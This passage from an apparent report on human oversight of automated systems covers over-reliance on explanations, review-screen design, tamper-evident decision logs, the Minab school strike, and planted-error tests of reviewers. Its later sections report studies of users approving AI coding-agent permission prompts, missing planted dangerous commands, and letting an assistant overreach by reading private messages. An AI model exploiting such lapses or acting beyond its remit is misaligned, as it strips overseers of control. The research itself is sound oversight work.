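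This improvement does not help oversight, because reviewers catch no more of the AI's errors. If the AI were right in 900 of 1,000 cases and reviewers behaved like these participants, explanations would lead them to follow about 42 more pieces of correct advice. They would still let through about 60 of the 100 errors. An organisation that measured only overall results would see them improve and might conclude that its reviewers had become better at catching mistakes.

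Breaking a recommendation into separate parts made participants less likely to override wrong advice, even though it may make a system look more transparent.

The EDPS describes an earlier experiment, from 2021, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system and various kinds of explanation. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that was limited but easy to interpret. The wrong recommendation might have misled some of them even without an explanation, but the explanation clearly did not protect them from the error.

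In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a more hopeful result. In five experiments, a total of 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as solving the maze, they tend to accept the AI's answer without doing either.

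Simple explanations helped in the maze but failed in the clinic, probably because an explanation can be easy to read without being easy to check. Anyone can trace a suggested route through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall. The claim that a drug suits a patient's symptoms takes two seconds to read, but checking it could require as much medical knowledge and effort as choosing a drug.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, while clickable sources made them more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. Readers can check a claim against a source, but an explanation may only repeat the claim at greater length.

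Where an explanation appears can also matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites studies showing that highlighting the relevant words inside the material under review reduces mental effort and helps people judge whether the AI is right. Wrong visual and written explanations can mislead people more when shown together, but people are more likely to question the AI when the two conflict. That is a reason to draw them from different data, since two explanations produced by the same faulty model will usually agree.

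### What this implies under time pressure

If a reviewer needs six minutes to assess a loan application from scratch, an explanation that takes three minutes to check halves the work, provided the reviewer has at least three minutes. A reviewer with only one minute can neither redo the assessment nor check the explanation, but can still read it and may be persuaded by it. An explanation that improves oversight when reviewers have enough time could therefore make it worse when they are rushed.

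Spatola argues that users in public agencies may defer to a system if its explanation is too hard to verify in real time. In high-pressure workplaces, productivity targets and a history of helpful output can make routine acceptance seem reasonable. He also reports from his own research that people relied increasingly on systems that gave direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors.

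The time needed to check an explanation therefore belongs in the window test, as part of the time to understand. A designer who has 20 seconds of a reviewer's attention should look for one fact that the reviewer can verify in that time. In Ana's case, the screen could show the date of birth on her application next to the one on the debt record. A mismatch would expose the mix-up almost instantly, which no list of percentage points could do. Comparing the dates would not reveal that the model had learned a false lesson about new jobs, so somebody with more time would have to look for such faults in the model.

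*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the methods for reducing over-reliance into two groups. The first encourages people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the second helps them understand the AI and its reliability, through explanations or statements of its confidence. For a single urgent case, the first group looks more promising. Understanding the AI is still worthwhile, but reviewers can do most of that in training.

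### Screens for fast systems

People who oversee a system may end up redoing its work unless the screen gives them a different task. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 test answers, some written by students and some by another AI model. This allowed less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants still began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and often frustrating.

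The participants then designed better screens on paper. All four groups sorted or grouped the answers so that an overseer could concentrate on some of them. One idea was a separate area for students close to failing, where a small error would matter most. Another was to start with the answers the AI was least certain about. Faas and colleagues also suggest showing the AI's average certainty for each type of exercise, which may reveal its strengths and weaknesses better than a separate figure for each answer. These ideas come from a small group, and the workshops did not test whether they help people catch more errors.

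Showing exceptions is probably the only practical approach at machine speed, but a list of low-confidence cases leaves out mistakes the system made with high confidence, as does routing by confidence. Many participants also wanted to look at answers with zero or full marks, because they expected the AI to do worse on extreme cases. A designer can combine several such lists and add a few ordinary cases chosen at random.

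For the bank's analyst, the exception is the system's behaviour as a whole. A useful screen might show:

- 90 accounts frozen since 02:00 (usual number: 15)
- Same main reason for 84 of them: login from an unfamiliar country
- Location data: last update at 01:52
- Customers contacted: none
- Freezes lapse after 24 hours

An analyst could read this in about ten seconds and suspect the location service. The third and fourth lines are especially useful because they show which evidence is missing. Many screens don't show that evidence is missing, or they fill the gap with something that looks like evidence. At Citigroup in 2022, a missing index price became a price of −1, and the trader saw a plausible total. The word "unknown" in place of that total would have been much harder to mistake for the intended sale. Before a military strike, the equivalent might be a line stating that no source outside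 the AI system has confirmed the target.

The designer should include only the unknowns that could change the decision, because a screen can't list them all and operators would scroll past a long list. The EDPS similarly advises against giving operators too much information, though it also warns against oversimplifying. It notes that even the colours on the screen can nudge people towards accepting a decision hastily.

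The buttons need as much thought as the information. Faas and colleagues give the example of a grading screen with a "change" button but no "accept" button, which is meant to stop overseers from re-grading every test. Every mark then stands unless somebody objects. That suits grading, because there is time to correct a mark later, but the same design for irreversible payments would in effect approve every payment by default.

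Where a person must approve an action before it happens, the screen should have an approve button and a reject button, with neither selected in advance. Pressing Enter should not approve anything, and rejecting should take no more effort than approving. If the bank wants a written reason for each rejection, it could ask for an equally short one for each approval, or let the reviewer reject first and write the reason after the urgent cases are finished. The screen should also show what the system will do if the reviewer doesn't answer in time.

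## Keeping an unbroken record of data and decisions

The bank's analyst could suspect the location service because the screen showed when the service last updated. The software could show that time only because it had stored it with the readings. Data continuity means keeping the same kind of record for everything that leads to a decision and everything that follows from it.

### The two jobs of a record

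The analyst who takes over needs the same current data that the software had, but a dashboard often draws on its own copy, which might refresh only every 15 minutes. If that copy still held the correct locations from before the failure, the analyst would see frozen accounts whose owners all appeared to be at home, and might lose several minutes wondering why they were frozen.

An investigator needs to see the data the software had when it acted, including any errors. If the location supplier sends corrected readings at four o'clock and the bank overwrites the wrong ones, an investigator who opens the file in March will find that the customers were at home in Ghent, and may conclude that the software froze their accounts for no reason. The bank can prevent this by storing, with each record, both the time it describes and the time the bank received it, and by adding corrections without deleting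 the originals.

With a good enough record, the investigator can replay the decision by feeding the same inputs to the same version of the software. They can then swap the wrong location for the right one, and if the freeze disappears, the location feed caused it. Replay is less reliable with AI models, because some produce different outputs from the same input and suppliers retire old versions. The bank should therefore also store the original output, which it may be unable to reproduce.

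### What one record should hold

A single freeze from that night might leave this record:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Login from Brazil at 02:30; location data 38 minutes old |
| Source | Location supplier's feed, format version 4 |
| Model version | Fraud model 7.2 |
| Limits in force | Balances up to €20,000; 100 freezes an hour; approved by the head of fraud |
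| Output | Fraud score 0.91; freeze the account |
| Human action | Analyst opened the alert at 03:01:10 and paused the software at 03:04:35 |
| Effect | Account frozen at 02:30:04; card payment refused at 02:33; freeze lifted at 09:15 |
| Synchronised time | All times in UTC, the world's reference time, accurate to one millisecond |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes a similar chain, called "decision–action lineage". It has a separate entry each time one AI agent hands work to another. Without those entries, an investigator might find an agent's decision sensible and never learn that another agent had given it a false summary of the customer's file. The chain also records recommendations, decisions and actions separately, so that an investigator can tell whether the software froze an account by itself or an analyst froze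 it on the software's advice.

The name in the "limits" row also matters, because an entry such as "service account 14" shows only that the system accepted a password. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols for AI agents can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what authority it acted.

### Fifty decisions in an unknown order

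When a record draws on several machines, their clocks need to agree. Suppose a payment system makes 1,000 decisions a second and a supervisor orders it to stop. The supervisor's console records the order at exactly 14:00, but an investigator later learns that the payment system's clock may have been up to 50 milliseconds slow. Nobody can then tell whether the roughly 50 decisions it timed in the last 50 milliseconds before 14:00 came before or after the order. If each was a payment of €20,000, about €1 million is in dispute. If either clock could have been the slow one, the number of decisions in doubt doubles to about 100.

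The EU's rules on clocks in financial markets are strict enough to prevent this. A firm that uses high-frequency trading techniques must keep its clocks within 100 microseconds of UTC, so two such clocks can differ by at most 200 microseconds. The payment system would usually make no decision in that time. The tolerance is one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for deals made by voice.

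Systems can sometimes establish the order of events without accurate clocks. If every event passes through one machine, that machine can number them in sequence. Systems can also record which message each action answered, which shows that the action came after the message. Neither method helps much when the supervisor's console and the payment system belong to different companies that share no messages, so those companies still need accurate clocks.

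### What the rules make organisations keep

Under RTS 6, a European trading rule, a firm that uses high-frequency techniques must record the details of each order immediately after submitting it and keep them for five years. Any firm that trades by algorithm must also record each material change to its software, including when it happened, who made it and who approved it. The firm's surveillance system must be able to replay orders and trades.

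The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of decision but is less specific. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale, and supervise it in use. The article lists what to log only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

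Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for a decision about a person's life, because someone who discovers after seven months that software wrongly rejected their job application might find that the employer has lawfully deleted the evidence. Each duty covers only the logs that a company controls, so an employer whose supplier holds the logs should also secure access to them by contract. The EU has postponed all three articles.

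The Pentagon adopted a different kind of rule in September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that requires software teams to record the models, versions and "significant datasets" they used to generate or test software. This information goes into a package of evidence that resembles a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. If a model turns out to insert a particular security flaw, the department could find the software that model helped write.

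The instruction also requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Developers remain fully accountable for the code, and MeriTalk adds that approved AI services must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. These requirements are sensible, but they cover how developers produce software and would not preserve the data a finished program used to recommend a target.

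NATO's and the Pentagon's calls for traceable AI come closer to that, but they set no list of fields and no retention period.

| Rule | What an organisation must record | Human actions covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rules | Orders, software changes and accurate times | Who made and approved each material software change | Binding EU law |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Expressly, only who verified a remote biometric match | Binding EU law, mostly from December 2027 |
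| Pentagon software instruction | Models, versions and significant datasets | Approval is compulsory for critical changes, but the list of things to record does not mention it | Binding within the department |
| NATO and Pentagon AI principles | Traceable methods and data, in general terms | Not specified | Policy commitments |

An organisation could probably comply with every rule in the table without keeping a copy of what was on the reviewer's screen, but an investigator will need one.

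### How records go wrong

Stale data is hard to notice because an old value looks like a new one unless its age is recorded with it. That age should be counted from when somebody observed the fact, because a 2019 file copied to a new server on Monday may carry Monday's date. Whoever approves an action envelope can set a maximum age for each input, perhaps two minutes for a login location and a year for a home address, and have the software treat anything older as missing.

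A lost connection can look the same as a period with no events. To distinguish them, a feed can send a short "still here" message every second, even when there are no events, and the software can mark the data as unknown after three missed messages. When the connection returns, twenty minutes of delayed events may arrive at once. Software that dates them by arrival will record a sudden burst of activity and may freeze accounts because of it.

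A change of format can do more damage than a lost connection because the data keeps arriving. Suppose a supplier starts sending the bank amounts in cents instead of euros. A €150 purchase arrives as 15,000. The software accepts this as a valid number and treats the customer as a big spender. The bank should reject format versions it does not recognise. In case the supplier forgets to change the version number, the bank should also compare each day's figures with the previous day's. An average payment that rises a hundredfold overnight is almost certainly an error. Keeping the original messages lets the bank work out the correct amounts later.

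Logs often leave out the context of a decision. An entry such as "approved, user 4127, 14:02:11" doesn't show how long the file was open, what evidence it contained or how many other cases were waiting. Missing context can also slow the response to an emergency, as when Knight Capital's staff could not tell which system had produced the firm's unwanted positions.

The remaining failure is deliberate. An operator who made a mistake, or whose company faces a lawsuit, may be able to edit the log. A *tamper-evident log* makes such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the record changes. Each new fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint:

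hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here r is a record, h is its fingerprint, and H is the hash function. If somebody edits record 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match.

The operator could get round this by recalculating all the later fingerprints. To prevent that, the organisation can send its latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, every minute. If someone then changes a record made before the last fingerprint was sent, the recalculated fingerprints won't match the outsider's copy. At 1,000 decisions a second, up to 60,000 recent decisions can still be edited without detection, so there is good reason to send fingerprints more often.

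A tamper-evident log can show that a record was changed but cannot restore the original, so the organisation also needs a copy that the operator cannot access. The log also does not prove that a record was correct when it was made. If the location service wrongly placed a customer in Brazil, the log will preserve that error.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. *Minab School Strike* reports two, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three.

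The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound by about 2017, and showed a football pitch and brightly painted structures the following year.

Strong evidence also indicates that American forces carried out the strike, although their government has not formally accepted responsibility. A preliminary military inquiry reached that conclusion in March, according to officials quoted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's view that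 American forces had acted recklessly and had failed to update their intelligence or confirm that the building was a military objective. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

The account of what happened to the data is less certain, because most of it comes from unnamed officials and the Pentagon has not published its findings. The officials say an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times but did not update the database, which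 still classed it as military. According to the New York Times, the targeting staff's imagery was seven years old.

A different set of warnings may have reached the people in charge. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the platform for developing targets contained alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed such warnings. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

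If these accounts are right, the chain failed in two places that need different remedies. The analyst's note was lost because two systems were not connected, which an engineer could fix. The alerts about old data arrived, but commanders could continue without acting on them, as Citigroup's trader did with the pop-up in 2022. The remedy for that is a hard limit that blocks a target with outdated evidence until somebody outside the strike team has checked it.

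The age of the evidence matters more when the list is long. Suppose 1% of the buildings in a target database change use each year. Of 1,000 entries that nobody has checked for seven years, about 68 would be wrong, since 1,000 × (1 − 0.99⁷) ≈ 68. The true rate is unknown and probably varies widely by type of target, since runways, for example, seldom change use. But American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so even a small error rate could have put several civilian buildings on the list. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), the school had been on lists of "verified targets". A label like "verified" is of little use without a record of who checked the target and when.

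Accounts of AI's role seem to conflict. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. An American army officer makes a similar argument in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), blaming flawed intelligence. But in September, Bloomberg reported that some staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting platform, and expected it to catch outdated or contradictory information. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data", and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* notes that there is no evidence of a malfunction.

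Both accounts can be true, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, so users could easily assume that somebody had already compared them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggests that a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike, and that AI could have helped with these checks. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a source cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

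The full investigation may settle some of this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation had been almost complete for several months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon still described the investigation as unfinished.

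### Whether the record is worth keeping

Storage is the less serious cost. At 1,000 decisions a second and two kilobytes per record, a system produces about 173 gigabytes a day, or 63 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's records would cost around $1,300 a month. Video and other bulky inputs would cost far more, though when several decisions use the same input, an organisation can store it once and refer to it in each record.

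Connecting old systems is much more expensive. The main American target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors reported problems with it as early as 2020. An organisation that cannot afford to connect everything should start with the systems where its staff record doubts and corrections, because a missed correction can make an otherwise tidy file dangerous.

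Privacy is a stronger objection. A log of every input to a fraud-detection system also records where customers were and what they bought, and a log of every click by a reviewer is a form of workplace surveillance. The GDPR requires organisations to limit how much personal data they hold and how long they keep it. They can separate names from the rest of the record, restrict who can view it, and log each viewing.

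An organisation can delete personal data on schedule without breaking a log that nobody can alter if it keeps the data outside the log and puts only the data's cryptographic fingerprint inside. The software needs to mix a random value into each record before calculating the fingerprint, or someone could identify a customer by trying every likely name. Staff must delete that value along with the data. After that nobody can replay the decision, so the deletion date should come after the deadline for appeals.

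Armed forces and banks also have good reasons to keep records secret. A published targeting record, for instance, could expose an informant. But a cleared inspector can still read the whole file while the public gets a summary. A variant of the hash chain arranges the fingerprints in a tree, which lets an organisation prove that one record belongs to a log of a million records by disclosing about 20 fingerprints and none of the others' contents.

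Secrecy can also keep a record from people who need it. According to Cohen's sources, US Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews about Minab, although commanders still ordering strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. The sources also said that as of early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. That may justify a late final report, but hardly the withholding of a warning about old data from people choosing the next targets.

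Finally, even a perfect record may only document a failure. Leo XIV wants people to be able to reconstruct decisions, but a reconstruction cannot undo a child's death. It can help a family establish who was responsible and claim compensation, and it can show an organisation what to repair. Preventing the harm requires using the same data before the decision takes effect. An investigator can use an image's date after a strike, but the date protects the people in the building only if the strike is called off when the image is too old.

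## Testing whether the oversight works

Somebody has to give reviewers wrong cases to find out whether they would notice them. A complete record can show that a reviewer opened a case at 14:02 and approved it at 14:03, but not whether the reviewer would have noticed if the case had been wrong.

Many organisations only name a reviewer. The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions that can make this look sufficient. Two are about the technology: that a system will stay within the conditions it was designed for, and that it will hand over to a person when it doesn't. Seven are about how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation doesn't influence judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, and that this person has the authority and the controls to override it. They also assume that people and machines do better together, that explanations improve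 oversight, and that a person can make up for a poor system. The last three are about the reviewers: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to protect the people affected.

Oversight can be ineffective even when a reviewer is formally assigned. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An inspector who asked only whether a person could change the result would have missed these obstacles.

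### What to measure

The most direct way to measure oversight is to put cases with known errors into the queue and record the share that reviewers catch. Testers should also count how many sound cases the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

For systems that people can halt, testers should measure the time from the alert until the stop takes effect, and compare the slowest runs with the intervention window.

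Override rates are much easier to collect, but hard to interpret. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

An override rate alone does not show how well a reviewer catches errors. Suppose two reviewers never override a correct decision. Both will have an override rate of 1% if the first catches every error made by a system that is wrong in 1% of cases, and the second catches a tenth of the errors made by a system that is wrong in 10% of cases. In 1,000 decisions, the first reviewer lets no errors through and the second lets through 90. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That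 rate is consistent with a good system, but also with officers accepting its recommendations without thinking about them.

A good way to test the oversight is to have someone independent decide a sample of cases again. The sample should include outputs that the reviewer accepted, since any missed errors will be among them. This works best when the right answer eventually becomes known. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays, but rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have. Requiring more overrides wouldn't help, because reviewers could meet a quota by changing good decisions.

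People may also disagree about what counts as a right answer. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Their managers might have approved of many overrides that an applicant would call wrong.

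All these measures should cover the end of a shift, because a reviewer who catches nearly every error at the start may be much less reliable by then.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in cases with known answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

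The experiment used no real AI system, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong in 30% of cases. The experiment is good evidence that bad advice can lead experts away from answers they would otherwise have reached, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary hospital work.

Training doesn't seem to eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.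 According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the scores average all six cases, the drop on the three with planted errors was probably larger.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce automation bias among 72 physicians. Half saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its recommendation in each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings, so the ratings would help less with errors that all four models tend to make.

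The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work. A bank that requires staff to justify in writing each rejection of its system's decisions could test for this effect by dropping the requirement for a month and seeing whether they catch more planted errors.

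### Watching for rare faults

The overseer of a reliable system may spend hours with nothing to correct. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers monitored a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and had to judge each significant change it made. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart, and the volunteers reacted more slowly after longer waits. The experiment can't show how slow a real overseer would become, because the sample was very small and the longest wait was far shorter than a quiet night shift.

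Attention can also fade quickly. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites research in which the vigilance of highly trained lifeguards dropped significantly within ten minutes of continuous watching. Air traffic controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours, according to *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*. A twenty-minute test at the start of such a shift would reveal very little about a controller's attention at the end.

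Improving a system can make people worse at catching its remaining errors. In an experiment described in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched for targets with the help of a mock model that drew boxes around possible targets. As the model became more accurate, participants became more likely to accept a box around something that wasn't a target. Their overall results still improved, because the model made fewer errors.

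Oversight can get weaker while results get better. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its reviewers, who now have less to do, catch 50% of errors instead of 80%. The share of cases with an undetected error falls from 2% to 0.5%. Then a faulty update returns the error rate to 10%. If the reviewers still catch only 50% of errors, 5% of cases now contain an undetected error, more than before the improvement. Only a test of the reviewers would have revealed this risk before the update.

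People can also trust machines too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but still less than its reliability warranted. Such people would do well on planted errors but badly on sound cases, which is another reason to count both.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Results vary a great deal between experiments, so researchers have pooled them. The best-known attempt, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*), combined more than 100 experiments and compared human–AI teams with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average the teams did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teaming up improved performance when the person alone was better than the AI and reduced it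 when the AI alone was better.

Later work has qualified this result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022–23. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies with a usable comparison and found that only ten told participants the correct answers. People who never learn whether the AI was right can't easily work out when to trust it. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, teams performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.3 standard deviations better, though the estimate was also consistent with no gain. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them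 might explain the difference.

The original team has since built a version that updates itself, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only a small amount of their work.

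These analyses measure how well people did a task, which is not quite the same as how well they oversee a system. A person working with an AI could do slightly worse on average than the AI alone and still stop the one order that would have bankrupted the firm. But the results count against the assumption that adding a person must help. An organisation that wants to know whether it does should compare the software alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases, though most probably skip the first two.

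### What users of AI agents approve

AI agents that ask for permission produce large records of human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't agree to everything, but they often reject a plan just because they want something different. Most permission prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval, so the 97% alone cannot show whether anyone is paying attention.

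Anthropic ran a planted-error test. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%), with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these two figures come from different people, and some of the drop may be because testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts.

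An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Human review therefore added almost nothing to the classifier in this study. The result calls for caution because the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and because Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is so large that careful reviewing in real work probably wouldn't close all of it.

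People who don't write software do somewhat better, at least with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 participants supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the request. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since many travellers would be happy for an assistant to ring the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. But twelve also let it read private messages.

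Another 35 participants set standing rules in advance, much like an action envelope. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", which put off the decision. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Even so, they reported feeling about as much in control as the other participants. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar gap with a new screen for checking an agent's work. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Asking overseers whether they feel in control is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

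Incident reports are another kind of evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Such reports help show how oversight fails, but not how often, because people don't file reports when a prompt works.

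### Running a test

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for years. Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable moments, and screeners immediately learn whether they caught them. This measures screeners' performance, trains them and keeps them alert.

The bank from the earlier sections, with 17 reviewers and 1,000 flagged cases a day, could do something similar. Testers might copy old mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to another customer with the same name, into about ten extra cases a day. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take an hour of the team's time. If a reviewer approves a planted case, the software has to block the transaction before any money moves.

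How many errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted wrong figures in company briefs and had an AI reviewer check them. When the wrong figure came from another company in the same brief, so that it appeared twice, the reviewer caught 89%. It caught only 44–67% of the other kinds. A test that used only the easy kind would therefore overstate the reviewer's accuracy. The experiment also suggests that AI reviewers need the same tests as people. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked far fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a mistake, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

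Planting errors more often than real ones occur can also inflate the test result. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. If real errors occur once in 10,000 cases and testers plant one in every hundred, reviewers will probably be more alert than usual. They will stay more alert if the organisation plants errors permanently, but a test that lasts a single week will overestimate how well they normally perform.

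Staff should know that planted cases exist, though not when to expect them. Secret tests might give a more natural result the first time, but staff would find out and resent them.

A stop drill should use the same alarm, phone, permissions and stop button as a real emergency. The retailer with the faulty refunds could send a burst of small refunds to dummy accounts at three in the morning, without warning the engineer, and measure the time until the last one is blocked. A rehearsal on a test server at noon would miss an expired password or a phone on silent. Live drills could disrupt real business, so the retailer should cap the refund total and have someone standing by who can end the drill.

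Testers should also vary the workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as cases arrive, and shows that referring more cases to the reviewer can make a system less safe. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people, but a bank can check it by sending half the team twice as many cases for an afternoon. A second team would need to recheck the real cases from that afternoon, since it would be unfair to let customers suffer from mistakes caused by the experiment.

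### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers catch all 30 errors that testers plant. This doesn't show that they catch everything. If their true miss rate is *m*, and each planted error is an independent trial, the chance of catching all *k* of them is (1 − m)ᵏ. The highest miss rate that would still give a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

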